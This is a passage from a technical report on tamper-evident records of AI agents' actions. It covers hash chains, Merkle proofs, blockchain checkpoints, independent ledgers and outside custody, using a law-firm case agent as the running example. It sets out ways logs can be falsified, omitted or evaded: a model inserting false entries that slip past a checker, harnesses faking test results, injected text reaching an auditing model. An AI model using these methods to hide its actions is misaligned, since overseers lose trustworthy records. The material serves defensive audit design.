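If the firm corrects entry 4 too, no check fails. Whoever controls the whole log can change any entry and recompute every later fingerprint to produce a valid chain. At the speed Bindschaedler and colleagues measured for writing entries, about 48 microseconds each, a program could rewrite a million of them in under a minute.

The firm could also delete the end of the log. Deleting entries 3 and 4 would remove the refused email to the rival address and leave two entries that still form a valid chain. Sharif's format ends each session with a closing entry that gives the number of entries, so a missing closing entry is a warning. But the firm could blame a crash, which can also prevent the recorder from writing one, and a firm that controls the log can write a new closing entry.

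If the recorder digitally signs each log entry with a secret key, an intruder who can edit the log but doesn't have the key can't produce a valid replacement. Nian and colleagues rank log protection on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Even at the highest level, a firm that holds the signing key can rewrite the log and sign it again. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) states in *NovaFabric* that his own system, which seals complete records of agent runs, has this limit, and that no later check will detect a false record signed by someone who holds the key.

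### How a checkpoint exposes a rewrite

A checkpoint is a copy of the latest fingerprint that the firm gives to another party. When the case agent finishes, the firm could send its client the number of entries (4) and the fingerprint (a2ce). The full fingerprint is 32 bytes long and contains none of the case documents.

If the firm later rewrites entry 2 and recomputes the fingerprints from that entry onward, the last fingerprint becomes 0d73, which doesn't match the client's copy. If it deletes entries 3 and 4, the log has two entries instead of four and ends in 81d4. The client can detect both changes but can't tell from one checkpoint which entry the firm altered. Earlier checkpoints help locate the change. If one taken after entry 1 still matches, the firm must have changed a later entry.

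A checkpoint covers only the entries that existed when the firm sent it. If the agent adds entries 5 and 6 the next morning, the firm can alter or delete them freely until it sends another checkpoint. It can also falsify entry 2 before sending the first checkpoint.

Schneier and Kelsey faced a similar limit in 1999, when they designed a log for a computer that an intruder might later control. The computer replaces its secret key after each entry and erases the old one, so an intruder can't forge entries from before the break-in but can still write false ones afterwards. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the same limit and use frequent checkpoints to shorten the period in which an attacker could change recent entries.

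The firm could also keep two versions of the log, sending the client a checkpoint from one and its insurer a checkpoint from the other. Each would then see a log that matches the checkpoint they hold. They would discover the discrepancy only by comparing their checkpoints, or by using a service that publishes the same checkpoints to everyone.

### Merkle trees and short proofs

Checking a single entry against a checkpoint is slow with a hash chain, because the client needs every later entry to connect it to the last fingerprint. In a log of a million 512-byte entries, checking entry 2 could require about 512 megabytes of data, including entries about the firm's other clients.

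A Merkle tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. For the four entries, let *Lᵢ* = *H*(*rᵢ*). The recorder computes a single fingerprint for the whole log, called the root:

root = *H*( *H*(*L*₁ ‖ *L*₂) ‖ *H*(*L*₃ ‖ *L*₄) )

Suppose the client holds the root as its checkpoint and wants to confirm that the log contains the email in entry 2. The firm supplies entry 2 and two fingerprints, *L*₁ and *H*(*L*₃ ‖ *L*₄), which make up an inclusion proof. The client then

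1. hashes entry 2 to get *L*₂,
2. joins *L*₁ and *L*₂ and hashes them,
3. joins the result to *H*(*L*₃ ‖ *L*₄) and hashes again, and
4. compares the answer with the root.

If the firm had changed the number of attachments, the answer would be different. The client never sees the other three entries.

Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold and adds one fingerprint to the proof. A million entries need 20 levels (2²⁰ is about 1.05 million), so the proof needs about 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. An inclusion proof shows that the log contains a given entry, but it doesn't rule out that the log also contains a second, unreported email. To check that, the client has to see all the entries. Even then, the agent may have sent an email that the recorder did not capture, which is the subject of the next section.

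Seyedkazemi Ardebili credits Crosby and Wallach with an efficient tree for logs that grow. Their 2009 design also allows short consistency proofs, which show that a new version of a log contains all of an earlier version unchanged. The client can therefore confirm, without reading the entries, that the firm has only added to the log since the last checkpoint.

Certificate Transparency, specified in 2013, uses such trees across the internet to keep public logs of the certificates that browsers use to verify websites. A site's owner can check these logs for certificates issued without permission. Certificates are easier to log this way than a law firm's emails because they are meant to be public.

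### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder combines these methods. It intercepts each tool call, writes an entry, and links it to the previous one in a hash chain. After every 100 entries, it builds a Merkle tree and combines the tree's root *Mₜ* with the result for the previous batch:

*Rₜ* = *H*(*Mₜ* ‖ *Rₜ*₋₁)

Deleting an entire batch therefore breaks the link to the next one. The recorder also publishes each *Rₜ* on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain, so that it serves as a checkpoint anyone can read. Bindschaedler and colleagues call this anchoring.

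They built the system one layer at a time and attacked each version at ten positions in a simulated log of 10,000 events. The table shows how often the verifier detected the attack.

| Attack | No protection | Hash chain | Merkle trees added | Anchoring added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
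| Keep a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain caught the attack at nine of the ten positions, which is where the 90% comes from. It missed the attack on the last entry because no later entry exists to reveal the change. An attacker who targets the last entry would therefore succeed every time, not 10% of the time.

In the third column, Merkle trees closed the gap because the verifier still had the fingerprints from when the recorder sealed the batch. An attacker who controls the recorder's machine could replace those fingerprints too. Protection against a dishonest operator therefore comes from the published checkpoint or another copy outside the operator's control. None of the versions raised a false alarm.

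The complete system took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging, so the protection and the extra fields added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Signing the blockchain transaction at the end of a batch took about 30 milliseconds, but a deployed system could do this in the background. The test didn't include the time for the blockchain to accept the transaction.

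Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing the checkpoints would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They measured the computation on a test network and assumed the prices, including $2,500 for one ether.

Larger batches cost less but leave recent entries exposed for longer. At one event per second, batches of 1,000 would cut the cost to $0.23 and leave about 17 minutes between checkpoints. The law firm's agents make only 400 calls a day, so a batch of 100 would take about two working hours to fill. At the assumed prices, the firm could publish a checkpoint after every call for about 92 cents a day. For a low-volume agent, sending checkpoints on a schedule or after each task makes more sense than waiting for a full batch.

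The workloads were synthetic except for five recorded runs of a coding agent, which contained 38 events in total and no approvals or delegated tasks. This hardly affects the detection results, which follow from the mathematics of hashing, but it makes the speed and storage figures less certain for agents that read long documents. Bindschaedler and colleagues also state that they do not aim for completeness, so a tool call that bypasses the recorder leaves no log entry to protect.

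### Blockchain, timestamp service or transparency log

A firm can also give its checkpoints to a timestamp service or a transparency log. A timestamp service signs a fingerprint together with the date and time. A transparency log is an append-only list that returns a receipt for each item. The table is based on Bindschaedler and colleagues' comparison of the three options.

| | Timestamp service | Transparency log | Public blockchain |
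|---|---|---|---|
| What the client has to trust | The service | The log's operator | That the network keeps running |
| What both sides must agree on beforehand | Which service to use | Which log to use | Which blockchain account belongs to the firm |
| If the provider closes | The proof survives if someone kept copies | The proof survives if someone kept copies | There is no single provider, and the checkpoint stays on the network |
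| Cost per event | Low | Low | Medium |

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that when two parties have never agreed on whom to trust, the blockchain is the only place to put the checkpoints that works. The client still has to know which account is the firm's, or the firm could publish a second version of its log from another account. The firm therefore announces its account separately, for example in a signed document. If two checkpoints from that account have the same batch number, the earlier one counts.

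A law firm and its client already have a contract, which could name a timestamp service or a transparency log. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that either may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain in such cases. They didn't test these alternatives, so their experiment doesn't show that a blockchain detects more tampering. A blockchain has a clearer advantage when agents from two unconnected companies deal with each other and a dispute follows.

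The three methods also differ in how well they expose a second version of the log. A timestamp service signs whatever fingerprint the firm submits, so the firm could get valid timestamps for both versions and show them to different readers. A transparency log would list both checkpoints, where an auditor could find them, if the log's operator shows everyone the same list. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) don't assume that a single log can be trusted to do this. They propose that operators who need protection against a compromised log register records with several logs and check that the logs agree.

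None of these services has to store the firm's entries, so if the firm loses or withholds them, the client can prove that a log existed but not what was in it. The firm could also delay a checkpoint until it has altered the latest entries. A client that expects a checkpoint every hour would at least notice the delay.

### Confidential and deleted entries

A useful log of the case agent's work contains privileged documents, or at least their names and recipients, so the firm has to let an auditor check some entries without revealing the rest.

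Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents of each event with its own key and keep only fingerprints and basic details, such as the tool's name and the time, in the chain. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives three keys, decrypts those events, and checks that the hash of each one's contents matches the fingerprint in the log. But the recorder derives these keys from a single batch key, so a court order for that key would expose every event in the batch. A law firm should therefore keep different clients' events in separate batches.

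Sharif's format goes further and keeps raw inputs and outputs out of the log, recording a tool's arguments only as a hash. This protects a long document well, but short arguments are easier to guess. If an outsider knew that a call had one of 20 possible recipients and could predict the other arguments, they could hash all 20 combinations and see which matched. The firm can prevent this by adding a long random value before hashing, as long as it keeps the value secret and can produce it for an auditor.

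Privacy law may also require the firm to delete an entry. Under Sharif's rules, the firm replaces it with a tombstone, which gives the reason and date of the deletion and keeps the original entry's hash. The next entry still refers to that hash, so a verifier can accept the break in the chain. But no later fingerprint covers the tombstone. The firm could delete an embarrassing entry, cite privacy law as the reason and misstate what kind of action the entry recorded. The chain would still pass verification, and the client could tell only that an entry had been deleted.

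If the contents are encrypted, the firm can instead destroy the keys and leave the chain intact. It has to destroy or replace the key material from which the recorder derived the event's key, or the same key could be derived again. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether this satisfies European privacy law, because details left in the log may still identify a person.

### Protected logs in current agent software

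Most software for tracing agents doesn't keep tamper-evident records. Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of eleven tracing tools in June 2026 and found none that used cryptography to make changes to stored records detectable. The closest feature he found at the large cloud providers was AWS CloudTrail's signed digests, which protect records of requests to AWS services but not the prompts and responses of an agent's run. Nian and colleagues found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches they reviewed.

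Speed doesn't explain the gap. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a firewall for 14 agent frameworks that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. The median is over 150 times as long as Agent Flight Recorder needs to write an entry, because it includes sending the call to the firewall, scanning its arguments and applying the policy. Both delays are small compared with the second or more that a language model often takes to respond.

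Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. With 48 independent attacks, the true failure rate could be as high as 6%, and hand-picked attacks may not resemble those a firm will face. At the measured false-alarm rate, Aegis would stop about five of the law firm's 400 daily calls. The tests covered the firewall's checks but didn't measure how well its log would reveal tampering by an operator who has the signing key.

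Nian and colleagues also cite a scan of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, that produced 617 security findings. The scanner rated 269 of them critical, and 64% of the total concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. They infer that projects with such basic weaknesses are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is reasonable, because an attacker who can run commands through a tool may also be able to reach the log. But the scanner looked for security flaws rather than missing log fields, only 134 findings were in its highest confidence tier, and six projects are too few to represent agent software.

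### Drafts for a common log format

If every vendor uses its own log format, the client needs a different program to verify each vendor's logs. Several groups have submitted drafts for a common format to the IETF. Unlike the AIMS draft on authorization, which a working group has adopted, these are individual proposals. Anyone can submit one, and each version expires after six months unless a newer one replaces it.

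Sharif's draft (version 01, 19 August 2026) is the closest to the log described here. It defines a hash-chained entry for each action and allows signatures and outside timestamps. It also specifies a fingerprint for the whole session, which the operator can store elsewhere as a checkpoint.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) describes a record of the whole session, including messages, tool calls and, where available, the model's reasoning. The operator signs the record and can register it with a transparency log. An investigator could use the reasoning to look for cases where the agent's actions differ from its stated plan. But Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that the visible reasoning may not be what produced an action. The reasoning would also be one more confidential text for a law firm to protect.

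Kühlewind and Birkholz propose an architecture rather than a finished format. It keeps separate records of conversations with the user, actions, delegated tasks and permission changes, linked by a shared identifier. For the case agent, an auditor could follow that identifier from the lawyer's request through the approval to the email. The identifier also creates a privacy risk, because services that receive it can connect activities that would otherwise look unrelated.

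Two of the smaller drafts show why it matters who produces the evidence. In AGTP-LOG, a May 2026 proposal on the IETF's document server, the platform that runs the log signs the entries, so the agent can't forge its own. This doesn't help the client if the firm owns the platform. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) puts a hash-chained log, a signature and a verification program in one file. A client should check the log with a separate copy of the program, since a firm willing to falsify the log could falsify the included program too.

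*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a May 2026 request for a meeting to form an IETF working group on common audit records and ways to link them across services. Until there is an agreed standard, a firm that wants its client to verify a log has to specify which fields it hashes, in what order and in what byte format.

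## Independent records that reveal missing entries

Suppose the case agent sends outside counsel two emails, but its harness logs only one. The firm can sign the log, link its entries in a hash chain and give the client a checkpoint, and every check will pass, because nobody has changed an entry since the harness wrote it. The log has integrity, meaning its entries are unaltered, but it lacks completeness, which requires an entry for everything the agent did. Integrity also doesn't guarantee that an entry was true when the harness wrote it.

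The client needs an independent record to find the missing email. An independent record is an account of the agent's actions from a second writer, a component that neither the agent nor its harness controls.

### Comparing two records in both directions

For emails, the mail service's delivery log can be the independent record. An auditor first looks for deliveries with no entry in the agent's log, which are the emails the log omitted. The auditor then looks for entries in the agent's log with no matching delivery, which the harness may have invented.

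| Time | Agent's log | Mail service's log | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:40 | Counsel, one attachment | Counsel, one attachment | The records agree |
| 10:02 | Counsel, two attachments | Counsel, five attachments | One record is wrong about the attachments |
| 10:15 | No entry | Counsel, one attachment | The agent's log omitted an email |
| 10:30 | Counsel, one attachment | No entry | The entry is false, or the email never reached the mail service |

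An auditor who started only from the agent's log would miss the 10:15 email. Auditors of company accounts also check both that the recorded events happened and that the records include every event. Zhao notes that the international auditing standard ISA 315 calls the first occurrence and the second completeness.

Whether a record is independent depends on whose account the auditor is checking. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a harness that signs a receipt for every tool call, so that a program can compare the receipts with what the model tells the user. The comparison would reveal if the model told the lawyer it had sent an email when it hadn't, or left out one it had sent. But the harness writes all the receipts, so an auditor can't use them to find the harness's own errors.

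### What harnesses leave out of their own logs

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 open-source agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, but only the framework itself wrote to it. The other thirteen kept no such log.

A language model made these judgements by reading the source code, and had to quote a file and line for each. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 and gave partial credit on the last. Human annotators checked some of the audit's other findings but not this one. The audit left out Claude Code because its source code isn't public.

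Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of aider, a programming agent, to test whether the chain would reveal falsified records. They then altered aider to falsify the log. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a statement the model had never made, that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, but comparing the log with a record from outside aider exposed the falsification each time.

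Records can also have gaps when nobody has altered the software. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, or uses an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for another. It doesn't save the rejected reply or record the rejection. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%) were missing from the saved records of 19 runs. Of the missing calls, 21 came from replies with several calls and 14 had an argument that SWE-agent rejected. The researchers could not explain the other two.

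SWE-agent refused at least 35 of these calls, so the missing entries are mostly attempted actions rather than changes the model made. Attempts can still matter. For example, if the case agent's harness worked the same way and one model reply included calls to email both counsel and the rival address, the log would not show the attempt to email the rival.

The number of gaps depends on the model. By a slightly narrower count, SWE-agent produced misleading records in 4 of 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. A firm that tested its harness with one model could therefore start losing entries after switching to another. Across the five harnesses Dai and colleagues ran, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and all but two came from SWE-agent.

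### Can a reader spot a false log?

Dai and colleagues also tested whether people or language models could detect an altered log by reading it. They copied each of 115 logs and removed, rewrote or invented one entry in each copy. They refined the method until a Claude model that saw both versions side by side picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, so the test measures how well readers detect careful changes. Each reader then judged one log at a time.

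| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Unaltered logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini detected the most alterations, but it was also the most likely to flag a log as altered, whether or not it was accurate. It flagged altered logs at a rate about 43 percentage points higher than accurate ones, the same difference as for Claude. If ten of a firm's 1,000 logs were altered, Gemini would flag eight or nine of them, along with more than 400 accurate ones.

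Omissions are especially hard to notice because they leave nothing suspicious to read. In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues asked two models directly whether aider's logs were faithful. Claude doubted 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek doubted honest logs more often than incomplete ones, 11 of 14 compared with 8 of 14. The invented statement about the tests was easier to catch because the log contained no test output. Claude flagged it in all 14 cases and DeepSeek in 11.

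The models were much better at using a log to work out what had gone wrong in a program, naming the fault in 74% to 91% of runs. But they overestimated how well the evidence supported their answers. Each model had to quote passages from the log and mark which ones rested on something other than the agent's own words, and the share they marked was 18 to 55 percentage points too high. A firm can therefore use a model to understand what its agent did, but the model's confidence is not evidence that the log is true.

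### The outside ledger in Hearsay

A harness has to contact the model and act on files and programs, so Dai and colleagues placed recorders at those two points. A proxy logged every request to the model and every reply, and a second recorder logged each program that started and each file that changed. Together these records formed a ledger outside the harness.

A program then compared the ledger with the harness's log in both directions. It divided each log into units, such as one piece of model text, the arguments of one tool call or one tool's output, and looked for matching text. It used no language model to judge whether anything looked suspicious. Each log format needed a short rule for dividing it up, and most formats also needed exemptions for text that the harness legitimately adds.

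The table gives the results of two tests. In the first, the program read logs from runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Nobody had used these logs to write the rules for dividing them. In the second, the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before starting the runs with GPT-5.5.

| Test | Invented entries found | Rewritten entries found | Omitted entries found | All alterations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
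| Held-out logs in five formats | 38 of 43 | 28 of 28 | 43 of 44 | 109 of 115 |
| Rules fixed first, three formats | 19 of 19 | 16 of 17 | 29 of 30 | 64 of 66 |

The check for invented or rewritten entries falsely flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered held-out logs when it used the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand. After they added more exemptions, it flagged one. They had read these logs before writing some of the exemptions, so the lower number may understate the false-alarm rate.

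The second test avoids this problem, and the same check flagged none of its 84 unaltered logs. The check for omissions correctly reported SWE-agent's dropped calls in 15 of them. If the 84 logs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate would be about 3.5%, but they came from only 14 tasks, so the bound is somewhat less certain.

To check that the program had not avoided false alarms simply by being unable to detect mismatches, Dai and colleagues compared 199 unaltered logs with the ledger from a run of a different task. The program flagged every one. They later ran the two remaining harnesses under the same fixed rules, and the program found 52 of 56 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 56 unaltered logs. For one of these harnesses, the researchers had to change how they decoded the logs because the planned script failed to read them properly.

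An attacker who knows the rules can exploit what they allow. Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules and the ledger and had it try to add one false entry to each of 100 logs. The program caught all 65 entries with new text. It missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence, because it checked whether the ledger contained the text but not how many times. For the case agent, the equivalent would be logging one real email twice. A stricter version, which let each ledger entry match only once, caught all 50 attempts in a second round but wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered logs from one harness.

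A harness can also give the model the same false information that it writes in the log. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues set up a harness to replace the output of a failing test with a passing result before the model saw it. The ledger's copy of the model's messages therefore contained the false result too. But the ledger had also recorded the exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded or failed. Checking the exit code revealed the replacement in all 11 runs where there was a failing result to replace, and raised no alarm in 14 normal runs. A harness could similarly log an email as sent and tell the case agent that it was sent. The messages to the model would agree with the log, so only the mail service's record could show that the email was never sent.

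The proxy added a median of about one millisecond to each model call. As built, the ledger took 2.78 times as much space as the harness's logs, because it kept every version of files that some harnesses rewrote at each step. Dai and colleagues calculate that the necessary contents would take 1.08 times as much.

### The March email claim

An independent record is most useful when the auditor knows exactly what it has to settle. The invented emails from Zhao, used earlier to illustrate grants, are part of a longer case that starts with a firm's statement that "a person approves every external email". The statement doesn't specify a period, a policy or the evidence that would prove it wrong.

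For a claim to be auditable, Zhao requires four things before anyone reads the records:

1. the policy and its version,
2. the actions and the period covered,
3. the necessary records, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes them, and
4. the rule for reaching a verdict.

The firm then claims that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7, which requires an approved grant to cover each email's recipient and attachment. This claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets one approval cover a batch.

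Three logs, each written by a different system, can settle the claim. The agent's log shows what the agent reports having sent and which grants it names. The authorization server's log shows what a person approved. The mail gateway's log shows which emails left the firm and includes a hash of each attachment, computed by the gateway itself.

The evidence supports the claim if it shows that the records captured every email the claim covers and that each one met the policy. The records contradict the claim if they show that even one of those emails broke the policy. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. Zhao applies this rule to five sets of evidence.

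| Evidence | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's configuration, which allows email to any address and includes an approval step | The March claim is undecidable, because a configuration doesn't show what the agent sent |
| Email `tx-19`, for which all three records agree on the recipient and attachment | This email met the policy |
| Email `tx-23` to `press@example.net`, with a confirmation in the chat window but no grant in the server's complete log | This email broke the policy, so the March claim is contradicted |
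| Email `tx-31`, for which the agent's log names no grant and the firm lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable for this email, because the lost log may have contained a grant |
| A fourth email from the agent's account, which appears in the gateway's log but not in the agent's signed log | Undecidable for this email, because a person may have sent it from the same account |

If the server's log is complete, the second email settles the March claim. Without that email, the claim would still be unsupported, because nobody could tell whether the last two emails met the policy. Counting `tx-31` as a violation would be a mistake, because the lawyer may have approved a grant that is missing from the surviving records. The auditor should report the loss of the server's log as a separate fault.

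Because Zhao invented the records, the case explains how to reach a verdict but doesn't measure how reliably auditors would do so.

### Why one exception can refute a claim

An auditor with proof that one email broke the policy can reject the claim that every email followed it, even if half of the other records are missing. Confirming the claim is much harder, because the auditor has to rule out a violation among the emails that nobody recorded, however many approved emails are in the log.

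Zhao's proof compares two possible versions of March in which the agent's log is identical. In one, the agent sent only the emails in the log, all with approval. In the other, it also sent an unapproved email that the log omits. An auditor who reads only the agent's log has the same evidence in both cases and must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Signatures and checkpoints don't change this, because the omitted email leaves no trace in the log they protect. The mail gateway's log distinguishes the two cases.

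Refuting the claim can also require a complete record. The violation in the March case is a missing grant, and the auditor can establish it from the server's log only if that log contains every grant from the relevant period. To support the whole claim, the auditor also needs a complete log of deliveries.

Completeness also determines whether an auditor can rely on a sample, which Zhao does not discuss. Suppose an auditor picks 300 email deliveries at random from a complete gateway log and finds a valid grant for each. The 95% upper bound on the share of unapproved emails is then about 1%, by the formula for a test with no failures. If the auditor samples from the agent's log instead, the result does not cover emails missing from that log, however large the sample is.

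### Where to put the second writer

The broker can keep a second log that includes refused calls. Comparing it with the harness's log would reveal an attempt to email the rival address that the harness's log omitted. The mail gateway's records can't reveal that attempt, because a refused email never reaches the gateway.

But the broker both sends the emails and logs them, so an attacker who took it over could send an extra email and leave it out of the log. The gateway would still record the delivery if every external email had to pass through it. The firm therefore needs to compare the harness's log with the broker's to check attempts, and the broker's log with the gateway's to check deliveries. Each component should record the same identifier for an email, along with the recipient and the attachment's hash, so that the firm can match entries reliably.

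*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a similar record for programming agents. A separate component holds the agent's keys and writes a signed entry whenever it approves or refuses a request to use one. It also sends the latest fingerprint of its log to each service the agent contacts, so every service holds a checkpoint. If someone stops the component, a gap in its regular signed signals shows the interruption. Ganesan has not yet built the full system. The design also does little for local actions such as editing a file, which need no key. The harness can report these actions, but the log labels such reports as the harness's own account.

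A client may object that the firm runs both the broker and the gateway. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) makes this objection to most existing systems for signed records, and proposes that the service receiving the call should write the record. Under the proposed protocol, called Sello, the service signs a receipt with its own key. The receipt gives the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public transparency log.

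The service finds the right encryption key in the signed token that authorizes the agent's call. An agent can't substitute another key without invalidating the token's signature. For the case agent, an outside mail provider could issue a receipt for each email that neither the agent nor the firm could forge. The main obstacle is that services would have to do extra work, which Figuera acknowledges none currently has a reason to do.

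### Actions that both records miss

Neither the broker nor the mail gateway would record a script that uploads the folder to a website, so the firm still needs the sandbox's network limits. In the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, Dai and colleagues made the logging proxy the only way out, and no other outside connection succeeded. But an operator can wrongly believe it has closed every route, as OpenAI did with its package mirror. Zhao accepts that even a full set of records can't rule out an action that bypassed them all.

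A recorder can also miss part of an action. The proxy in Hearsay didn't capture the last tool output in a run, because that output never goes back to the model. The program missed only one rewritten entry in the 84 runs, a last tool output in which the harness's log had changed a failed test to a passed one.

When an agent and a person share an account, the independent record shows the action but not which of them took it. This is why the firm can't determine who sent the fourth March email. Ganesan describes the same problem with programming agents, which often use their developer's credentials, so the service can't distinguish the agent from the developer. The firm can avoid this by giving the case agent its own mail account and having the gateway record which program connected. A person who has the agent's credential could still send email as the agent, so the firm also has to keep that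 credential in the broker.

Two records also help little if their writers collude to falsify them, or if one administrator can edit both. Zhao's proofs assume that the second writer is accurate and that the team running the agent can't alter that writer's records. A mail gateway run by the firm's IT department may meet that condition if the dispute is about the agent's team, but its records are much weaker evidence for a client who suspects the firm itself. Figuera's protocol needs at least one honest service among those the agent calls. Even then, an honest mail provider can't expose a false receipt from a colluding document service if it has no record of that call.

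Dai and colleagues likewise assume that the operator of the ledger is honest, but they tested one way to check this. The model's provider kept its own copies of all 708 calls in the 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. In the later runs with the other two harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. An operator therefore can't count on getting a copy of every call, and the copies cover only what passed between the harness and the model.

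The results in Hearsay come from short programming tasks. Each run lasted at most seven minutes, so the 84 runs without a false alarm total less than ten hours. An agent that runs all day may summarise its own history, retry failed calls or pass work to other agents, all of which can add log text with no exact match in the ledger. The number of false alarms per log would also tend to rise as logs get longer. A firm should test the comparison on runs as long as its own before it treats an unmatched entry as evidence of a fault.

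## Outside custody of logs

The law firm's broker and mail gateway can reveal an email that the harness left out of its log, but the firm runs both. A client who suspects the firm itself needs records that the firm can't delete or withhold. A checkpoint isn't enough, because it contains only a fingerprint of the log.

An outside custodian can hold the entries too. But the case agent's log contains privileged documents, and each extra party that can read the log increases the risk that they will leak.

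### Five places to keep a log

The table compares five arrangements for the case agent. None of them captures an action that no component recorded, so the client needs an independent record whichever arrangement it uses.

| Who holds the log | What the firm can still hide or delete | What the firm can delay | Who can read personal data and secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate department of the firm | Anything, if management orders it | Any disclosure, until a court compels it | The firm's staff |
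| An outside witness with checkpoints only | It can destroy entries, but can't rewrite old ones unnoticed | The next checkpoint and the release of any entry | The firm's staff; the witness sees only counts and times |
| A custodian with encrypted logs | It can send false or unreadable entries, but can't delete delivered ones | Delivery, and decryption if nobody can open entries without it | The firm and whoever obtains the keys; the custodian sees times and sizes |
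| A custodian that can read the logs | It can falsify entries before delivery, but can't delete delivered ones | Delivery | The firm, the custodian's staff and anyone who breaks into the custodian's systems |
| Sealed hardware that answers agreed questions | It can supply false data, and can delete the data if it stores them | Any new question, by refusing to agree to it | The firm; everyone else gets only the answers |

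Having a separate department hold the logs gives little protection against a dishonest firm, but it helps against a careless team or an agent that tampers with its own records. If the compliance department keeps its copy on a system that the agent's team can't log in to, an engineer who wants to hide a mistake can't alter that copy without someone else's help.

A custodian that can read the log entries may notice the same day that an email has no approval. A custodian that holds encrypted entries can count them and confirm that nobody has changed them, but the firm could send it random bytes for months before anyone tried to decrypt one.

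Reading the log also exposes the custodian to whatever an attacker has written there. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) argues that anyone who treats agents as potential adversaries should regard their transcripts as untrusted input, and the systems that record and display them as critical infrastructure to be protected. If the custodian uses a language model to search the case agent's log, the hidden instruction in Exhibit 14 will reach that model too.

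### An auditor in a box

The last arrangement in the table, sometimes called an auditor in a box, replaces the human reader with a program that neither side can change alone. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that hides its memory from the machine's owner and can prove which code it is running.

The firm and the client first write and sign a plan that lists the data to examine, the code and any language model to run, and the answers to release. The hardware then produces a signed hash of the code it has loaded, and the client checks that it matches the plan. The firm encrypts the log with a key that only this hardware can use. The program reads the log and releases only the agreed answer.

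With the case agent, for example, ordinary code can check whether any email with an attachment left the firm in March without a matching grant. Checking whether any email to the opposing lawyer hinted at the settlement figure requires a language model, which can make mistakes. The plan therefore needs an appeals process that lets the firm submit further evidence to the same hardware after a false alarm.

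Restricting the output limits how much information can leak, even if the model misbehaves. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, so one question a week reveals at most 52 bits a year. If the client asked 20 questions a week, the maximum would rise to 1,040 bits a year, enough for a 130-character message. The plan should therefore also limit the number of questions.

The firm could cheat by giving the hardware an edited log. To prevent this, the program can reject any log that doesn't match the client's checkpoint, though a log that was false from the start would still pass. If the model's weights are public, the firm can also practise on its own copy until it finds injected text that makes the model answer "no". A private model is harder to practise on, but then somebody has to trust its supplier. The hardware may also have flaws, including some that leak data through timing or power use.

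The client also has to know what to ask. A person with broad access might notice a second mail account that nobody had mentioned, while the program would keep reporting only on the first. To address this, an auditor could visit periodically, confirm that the program still receives the real log, and propose new questions.

In this design, both sides see the questions, so the firm can prepare for them. A pilot by AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, kept the evaluator's questions hidden from the firm. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind staff as saying that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The pilot involved testing a model rather than examining an agent's log, but an auditor looking for misconduct in a log could also need to keep its questions secret.

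### An arrangement for the case agent

Encrypted custody probably suits the case agent best. The client mainly needs to know that the firm can't destroy the evidence, and a custodian normally has no reason to read privileged documents. The table sets out one possible agreement, with illustrative numbers. A firm's professional rules may require longer retention.

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Live delivery | The broker and the mail gateway each send encrypted entries straight to the custodian within ten seconds |
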